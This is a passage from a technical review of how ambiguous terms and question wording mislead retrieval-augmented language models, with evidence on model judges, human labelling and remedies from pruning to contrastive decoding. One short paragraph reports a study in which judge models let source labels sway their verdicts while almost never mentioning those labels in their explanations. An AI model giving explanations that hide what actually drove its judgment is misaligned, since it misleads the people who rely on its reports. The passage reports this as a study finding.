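The wording of the user's question can have an even larger effect. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models fixed descriptions of legal, medical and financial cases and varied the wording of the question. In one case, someone was planning to sue a shop, and the right category was "courts". The question could name that category or a wrong one, such as "consumer".

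On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time when the wording was neutral. Questions that favoured the right option raised this to 70–90%, and those that favoured a wrong one generally lowered it, to 48–62%. Accuracy changed much more for some models than for others. When only the phrasing of the question was biased, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.4% of the time if the phrasing favoured the right option and 34.3% if it favoured a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%.

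Average accuracy hid much of this inconsistency. The models answered 48–60% of the individual multiple-choice questions correctly, but got every version of the question right in only 1–35% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, no model got every version right for any case. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, answering without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may well do better.

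The question in a word-swap test should therefore avoid both framings. An example is "How did the researchers make sure their findings were reliable?" Testing every version of the passage with the same set of neutral wordings would show whether the term's effect depends on how the user asks.

### When people need to label the answers

A language model can label thousands of answers cheaply, but the wording of its instructions affects its labels. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge the same text twice, for example first on whether it was toxic and then on whether it was non-toxic. A consistent model would answer yes to one question and no to the other. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave contradictory answers in 5.69% of cases on average, and GPT-5 did so in 5.77%. Two of the smallest models did so in more than half. Llama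 models tended to answer yes to both questions, and OpenAI's models tended to answer no to both.

In that study, "framing" refers only to positive and negative versions of a question. The result still suggests a simple precaution of asking the judge both whether an answer has the testing frame and whether it lacks it, then having a person review any contradictory verdicts.

Random mistakes by the judge make a real effect look smaller. If the judge gives the wrong label to a share $e$ of the answers, whichever version they come from, then on average

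$$\text{measured effect} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true effect}$$

With $e = 6\%$, a true effect of 14 points would appear as 12.3.

Mistakes that depend on the version are more serious, because they can create an effect where none exists. The judge is also a language model, and it may default to the same sense of "cross-validation" as the reader model. Suppose the term doesn't change the framing, but 150 of the 200 answers to the original passage repeat it, and the judge wrongly labels 10% of those as using the testing frame. Those 15 false labels would produce an apparent effect of 7.5 points. All 15 pairs change in the same direction, so the result would be highly significant under McNemar's test. Subtracting the effect of the neutral swap wouldn't help, because the neutral version also contains the term.

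Hiding the term from the judge removes part of this risk, but reading the judge's explanations probably doesn't. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled answers with a source, such as an expert or an unknown author. The labels changed which answers the judge models preferred, but the models almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices.

People should therefore label a sample of answers whenever a model labels the rest, and the sample should include both versions of the passage so that it can reveal mistakes that depend on the version. Simple agreement with the human labels can be deceptive. In the worked example, only 64 of the 400 answers have the testing frame, so a judge that never found it would still agree with perfect labels 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

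$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that never finds the testing frame has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has 1. In Kim and Kim's study, the model judge agreed with people on 82.7% of decisions, for a kappa of 0.64. That is good enough for comparing systems but leaves considerable doubt about any single answer.

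For a small test, it makes sense for people to label every answer. Two people who know the subject could read 400 short answers in a few days, and their disagreements would show where the definition of the testing frame is vague. In a larger test, they should concentrate on the pairs whose label changed, because the result of McNemar's test depends only on those. They also need to check a random sample of the other pairs, since the judge may have missed changes there.

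Expert labellers matter most when the two senses of a term are close. Someone who has never done qualitative research may not notice that "the findings held up under cross-validation" is ambiguous, and could make the same mistake as the model.

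## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

The most promising remedies either tell the model what an ambiguous term means in its document or check afterwards which meaning the answer used. Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment that tested a remedy on a misread term in a retrieved passage. Most of the evidence instead comes from experiments that removed irrelevant text or tried to keep a summary's tone close to its source's.

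The table shows which of the two routes each remedy could block, and whether anyone has tested it on framing:

| Remedy | Route it could block | Tests on framing |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter retrieval threshold | Associations, from other passages | None |
| Context pruning | Associations, from other sentences | None |
| Highlighting | Default sense, if it marks the clarifying words | None |
| Neutral rewriting | Both | Spin in medical abstracts |
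| Definitions | Default sense | None, but tests on redefined words |
| Instruction to avoid a word | Neither reliably | None |
| Bias warning | Both, in principle | Tone of summaries, spin |
| Contrastive decoding | Both | A related method, on tone |
| Answering from each passage separately | Associations, from other passages | Tone, with parts of one document |
| Checking how the answer uses a term | Both | Tone, with general self-criticism only |
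| Asking the user | Default sense | None |

### Retrieving less text

A search step can drop every passage whose similarity to the question falls below a cutoff. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent the question $q$ and the passage $c$:

$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such cutoffs on the facts that chat assistants store about their users, such as that someone is vegetarian. When they raised the cutoff from 0 to 60%, the rate at which unrelated facts distorted answers fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which the model failed to make full use of a fact it needed rose from 20% to 97%. The higher cutoff must have kept nearly all the useful facts out of the prompt, along with the unrelated ones that could have distorted answers.

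Having a separate model choose the relevant facts was a better bargain. Distorted answers fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use a needed fact rose from 19% to 27%. (The benchmark's questions were selected because they made models fail, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use.)

Neither method can remove a misleading word from a passage that answers the question. The interview passage would pass any sensible cutoff, so "cross-validation" would still be in the prompt. A strict cutoff could make the error more likely by excluding another passage that explains the term.

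Context pruning removes sentences instead of whole passages. In *Provence* (2025), Chirkova, Formal and colleagues trained a small model to read the question and a passage together and estimate the probability that the reader model needs each token. The pruner keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens score above a cutoff. The training labels came from Llama 3 8B, which answered questions from retrieved passages and cited the sentences it used.

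The table compares Provence, at the higher of two cutoffs, with an older method called RECOMP, in which a model writes a short summary of the relevant information. The scores are the percentages of Llama 2 7B's answers that another model judged correct, and the brackets show how much of the text each method removed:

| Questions | Full passages | Provence | RECOMP summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 71.8 | 72.6 (76.0%) | 66.9 (94.5%) |
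| Combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 57.0 | 56.0 (82.4%) | 53.1 (94.4%) |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 80.7 | 80.3 (67.4%) | 68.2 (96.1%) |
| Course details (SyllabusQA) | 52.9 | 51.0 (76.5%) | 38.1 (98.9%) |
| News (RGB) | 93.5 | 96.3 (69.3%) | 90.7 (95.7%) |

Provence removed two thirds or more of the retrieved text and changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. Pruning can run in the same pass as reranking, and with about half the text removed, the reader models wrote their answers 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

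Pruning could weaken the association route by removing sentences that contain statistical vocabulary but don't help answer the question. It wouldn't affect the default sense, because the sentence containing "cross-validation" is the one that answers the question. Pruning is more likely to remove a sentence elsewhere that defines the term, since that sentence doesn't answer the question by itself. Provence also processes one passage at a time, and in a test with planted answers, it missed them more often when they were at the very beginning or end of a passage.

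### Highlighting the relevant sentences

A system can put markers around the relevant sentences instead of removing the others. *Say Less, Mean More* (Riaz, Riloff and Surdeanu, 2025) selected sentences by matching their words with those in the question and in a more general version of it. The software then searched for more sentences to cover any words still unmatched.

They tested this on five small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The largest gain was on a set of public-health claims, where Alpaca 7B's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 56.1%. Llama 2 7B's rose from 61.5% to 66.4% on the same claims, while Qwen2.5 3B's fell slightly. On questions about lesser-known people and things, three of the five models became slightly less accurate.

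The method handled arithmetic and negation poorly. When a question asked which human activities help the environment, most of the retrieved text was about harm, and the method didn't look for the opposite. It also worked poorly when the passages were ambiguous. For a question about the occupation of Antonio Álvarez Alonso, the passages described a footballer, a para-canoeist and a pianist, and the method could only highlight all of them or choose one arbitrarily. An evaluator rated the highlighted sentences as bad for 14 of 40 questions.

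Highlighting the selected sentences was much safer than giving the model only those sentences. On the health claims, removing the surrounding text lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 76.1% to 62.2% and Llama 2's from 66.4% to 54.8%. Provence's cuts hurt performance far less, probably because its trained selector processes the question and the passage together. If a weaker selector misses evidence, highlighting at least leaves that evidence in the prompt.

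In the interview passage, highlighting would mark the whole sentence, which contains both the misleading term and the words that explain it. Highlighting might help if the explanation were in a separate sentence that the model had overlooked. But it already works poorly on ambiguous passages, so it probably wouldn't help much with an ambiguous term.

### Rewriting the passage

Neutral rewriting replaces suspect wording before the text reaches the reader model. Changing "cross-validation" to "cross-checking", for example, would remove both the term's default sense and its associations, so rewriting is in principle the most complete remedy.

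The closest evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, who found that models rated treatments lower after reading neutral versions of abstracts, though some of those versions also reported different results.

Rewriting can also erase an intended meaning. Changing "we cross-validated the model" to "we cross-checked the model" would lose the statistical meaning. Replacing a contract's defined term "Trademarks" with the plainer "brand names" would mean that the contract's definition no longer applied.

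A language model that does the rewriting can introduce a worse error. It may default to the same sense of a term as the reader model and change "cross-validation" to "testing on held-out data". The reader model would then receive a false statement instead of an ambiguous one, with no trace of the original wording. Chirkova and colleagues point out that RECOMP's summaries can contain invented facts, and the figures above show how much heavy rewriting can reduce accuracy.

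A fixed list of replacements for particular documents, approved by a subject expert, would avoid most of these problems. The system should still keep the original passage to quote accurately from it.

### Adding a definition

A definition addresses the default sense directly and leaves the author's wording alone. It can come from the document's glossary, or a model can read the whole document in advance and note how it uses its specialist terms. The software then attaches the relevant note to every chunk that contains the term. For the interview study, the note could be:

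> In this study, "cross-validation" means comparing the interviews with the sites' incident records.

Attaching the note matters because search often misses definitions, as Wu and Xiao found with contracts. In their tests, the strongest models nearly always applied a meaning stated in the prompt when answering a question, but a weaker one often didn't. The tests didn't measure what models emphasised in longer answers.

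Each definition adds a line to the prompt, and someone has to decide which terms need one. An incorrect definition would affect every answer that uses the document, so a person should check the definitions of important terms. The words "coder" and "labels" would still be in the passage, so a definition might not prevent priming by association.

Giving only the intended meaning is safer. A note such as "this does not mean testing on held-out data" puts the unwanted phrase into the prompt, where contextual entrainment can make the model more likely to repeat it.

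### Telling the model to avoid a word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well such instructions work on Qwen2.5 7B. The 2,500 prompts each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___", and the instruction told the model not to use that word. The model broke the instruction more often when the word was already likely. With $P_0$ for the word's probability without the instruction, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the fitted relation is

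$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

A word with a 10% probability would therefore appear about 6% of the time despite the instruction, and one with a 90% probability about 39% of the time. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

For 624 prompts, the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. In 27.2% of these failures, the instruction had raised the word's probability. It had also done so in 12.8% of the successes, so naming a word backfired in about one prompt in six. In another 39.9% of the failures, the instruction lowered the probability noticeably but not enough. (These figures come from a corrected version of the study, for which Rana reran every experiment.)

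The result comes from one small model and one-word answers. Banning a word also doesn't change the interpretation behind it. A model that can't use "held-out data" can write "unseen cases" instead, and one that can't use "cross-validation" can still describe the statistical procedure.

Rana suggests instructions that don't name the unwanted word, but didn't test them. An example for RAG would be "Interpret technical terms as the passage uses them, and describe what the researchers did". Pulipaka and colleagues provide some support for conditional instructions of this kind. Telling models to ignore stored facts unless strictly necessary reduced leakage but also suppressed useful facts. A prompt that asked them to judge each fact's relevance gave a better balance. Pulipaka and colleagues developed that prompt using software that revised it in response to examples of failures.

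### Warning the model about bias

A more general approach is to warn the model that it may be biased. *AI Bias Warnings* (Everything-PR, November 2026), an article on a public relations trade site, describes a study in which warnings barely changed framing effects in three models, and the framing gap stayed at 54 points. The account is second-hand, and "framing" there probably means how a choice is described, as in the psychology of decisions, not the sense of a word.

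*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, gives more detail on warnings and evaluates 18 remedies, 15 meant for summaries and three for invented facts. The models summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the framing counted as changed if the two labels differed. The warning told the model that it was an unbiased summariser and should preserve the original sentiment and avoid framing bias.

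These are the percentages of summaries whose label changed, for reviews and then for news:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14.9 / 22.1 | 14.5 / 21.9 | 34.5 / 26.2 |
| Warning | 24.0 / 20.9 | 15.2 / 21.0 | 25.5 / 24.9 |
| Drafting, imagining biased versions and rewriting | 23.7 / 22.5 | 14.7 / 21.8 | 22.8 / 25.5 |
| Summarising parts separately, then merging | 21.0 / 27.6 | 16.5 / 28.5 | 28.0 / 27.7 |
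| Making negative words less likely | 18.9 / 29.6 | 13.6 / 24.9 | 25.0 / 28.9 |
| Self-debias decoding | 22.9 / 26.0 | 16.0 / 25.5 | 28.8 / 31.3 |

The warning lowered the rate on news by about 1 percentage point in each model, which could easily be chance. On reviews, it helped Phi-3 a great deal but made Llama 3.2 3B much worse. Llama 3.2 3B's rate on reviews was between 23% and 24% with each of the five remedies that changed only the prompts, so the new prompt format may have mattered more than their content.

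The full results of Alessa and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that targeted remedies can be effective. All 15 remedies lowered Phi-3's rate on reviews, which was unusually high to begin with. The rate fell in only 12 of the other 75 combinations of remedy, model and dataset. The classifier was 92% accurate on a sample of reviews, so its mistakes must account for some of the apparent changes.

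A specific warning seems to work better. In Yun and colleagues' study, asking models to look for spin before rating a treatment removed about two thirds of the effect of spin. The equivalent for priming would be to ask the model to state what each key term means in the passage before it answers.

### Changing the probabilities as the model writes

Software with access to the model's logits can intervene at each token. The simplest method is to lower the probability of every word on a list. To reduce negative language, Alessa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of negative words by 0.3, equivalent to subtracting about 1.2 from their logits. In the earlier made-up example, this would lower the primed logit of "testing" from 5.5 to 4.3, below the 5.0 for "comparing". But the software would have to know in advance that "testing" was wrong, and the same list would damage answers about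 studies that did use held-out data.

Contrastive decoding derives the correction from the prompt itself. The model calculates its logits twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once with a contrast prompt designed to bring out the unwanted influence. The software then computes

$$\tilde z_i = (1+\alpha)\,z_i^{\text{full}} - \alpha\,z_i^{\text{contrast}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For priming, the contrast prompt could keep "cross-validation" but leave out the incident records. Suppose that "comparing" has a logit of 5.0 with the full prompt and 3.0 with the contrast prompt, and "testing" has 5.5 and 6.0. With $\alpha = 0.5$:

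$$\tilde z_{\text{comparing}} = 1.5 \times 5.0 - 0.5 \times 3.0 = 6.0$$
$$\tilde z_{\text{testing}} = 1.5 \times 5.5 - 0.5 \times 6.0 = 5.25$$

"Comparing" now leads, because the evidence about incident records made it more likely while the term alone did not.

The correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. With these contrast logits, "testing" would need a lead of more than 1 logit with the full prompt to stay ahead after the correction. In a passage that mentions held-out data only briefly, the statistical meaning could be correct but still rank lower. The method also roughly doubles the computation per token, and someone has to write a suitable contrast prompt.

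Searches found no 2026 results for contrastive decoding on framing errors. The closest tested relative is self-debias decoding, one of the 18 remedies. It also runs the model twice, the second time after a prefix that names the unwanted quality. With $\Delta$ for a token's normal probability minus its probability after the prefix, the software multiplies the normal probability by

$$e^{10\Delta} \quad \text{if } \Delta < 0$$

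and otherwise leaves it alone. If the prefix raises a word from 30% to 50%, $\Delta$ is −0.2, and the software reduces the word's 30% to about 4% before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100%. In practice, this increased changes of tone in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. It is a poor recommendation for contrastive decoding, though the two methods use different formulas and the test concerned sentiment.

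Developers of open models could also ablate the attention heads responsible for entrainment, but doing so lowered accuracy on some other tasks and hasn't been shown to stop priming by related words.

### Answering from each passage separately

A system can have the model answer the question from each passage separately, then compare the answers. Vocabulary in one passage then can't affect the answer drawn from another. When comparing answers, the system can also count copies of the same text as one source, which would help reduce the effect of repetition that Naphade found in GroupQA.

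Answering from each passage separately doesn't help when the misleading term and the evidence are in the same passage. If five chunks of one report use "cross-validation", all five answers may contain the same mistake, and their agreement would make the mistake look more reliable. Separation can also remove context that corrects the meaning the model assumes by default, because the model can't use a definition in the second passage when it answers from the first.

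The closest test of handling passages separately is in the 2025 evaluation, where the software split each document into three parts, had the model summarise each one, and merged the summaries. For news, changes of tone increased in all three models, by 1.5 to 6.6 points. The parts came from a single document, so passages from independent sources might do better. Ten passages would need ten answers and a comparison, which is a lot of computation for a modest benefit.

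### Checking the finished answer

Checking whether a passage supports the answer can miss a priming error, so a check for priming has to examine how the answer uses the passage's key terms. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) used a small model to judge whether the retrieved text implied the answer. If it didn't, the system used an answer generated without retrieval. This kept retrieval from reducing accuracy but also discarded useful passages.

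This check would work poorly for the interview question, because the answer "they used cross-validation" would pass. If the answer about held-out data failed, the system would fall back on a model that had never been given the study.

A more suitable check has these steps:

1. The software finds technical terms from the passage in the answer, or asks a model which term the answer depends on.
2. In a new prompt, a model answers a direct question about the passage, such as "What did the researchers compare the interviews with?"
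3. A model compares this with the original answer. If they conflict, or if the answer leaves the term unexplained, the reader model revises it using both the passage and the direct answer.

The idiom experiments by He and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work, because models could nearly always recall the relevant scene when asked directly. The comparison in the third step is still essential, since a model can output the right fact without then using it.

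General self-criticism is less promising than a direct question about one term, which gives the model something definite to check. In the 2025 evaluation, each model drafted a summary, imagined biased versions of it and then rewrote it. This changed the rate for news by less than 1 point in each model.

The check needs at least two more model calls, so the user waits longer. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with its own experiments, found that existing remedies either worked only for certain biases or needed longer prompts, longer answers or repeated questions.

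Asking the user what a term means is useful only when the passage doesn't make it clear. If a report says only "we cross-validated the results", the system could ask whether the user knows which procedure the researchers used. Often the user won't know, because that is what they were trying to find out, and too many such questions would make the system tiresome to use. It is usually better to quote the sentence and say that the term could mean more than one procedure.

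### Fixing the cross-validation answer

For the interview passage, it makes sense to start with remedies that preserve the evidence and cost little. A word-swap test before and after each change would show whether it helped. A reasonable order is:

1. **Keep the whole sentence together.** If a chunk ends at "by cross-validation", the model never sees the incident records, and no instruction can make up for that. Overlapping chunks or splitting only between sentences would fix this at almost no cost.
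2. **Attach the definition.** It addresses the most likely cause and leaves the author's words intact. It also gives the model a phrase to use in the answer, "comparing the interviews with the sites' incident records".
3. **Add a positive instruction.** One line can ask the model to describe what the researchers did instead of only naming the method. Even if the model misreads the term, the mistake will then be visible to the user.
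4. **Check the answer with a direct question.** This could catch errors that survive the first three steps. Because it adds delay, a system might use it only for terms known to cause trouble or for answers with serious consequences.
5. **Prune irrelevant sentences.** If the answer still drifts towards held-out data although the definition is in the prompt, associations are a likely cause, and other sentences about classifiers or training data may be contributing. The pruner must keep the definition.
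6. **Replace the term.** "Cross-checking" would probably work in this passage, but a rule that made the same change everywhere would corrupt passages about statistics. A person should approve each replacement.

Contrastive decoding is worth trying only after these methods, because it needs access to the logits and a different contrast prompt for each kind of error. A stricter retrieval threshold isn't worth trying for this error, because the misleading word is in the passage the model needs.
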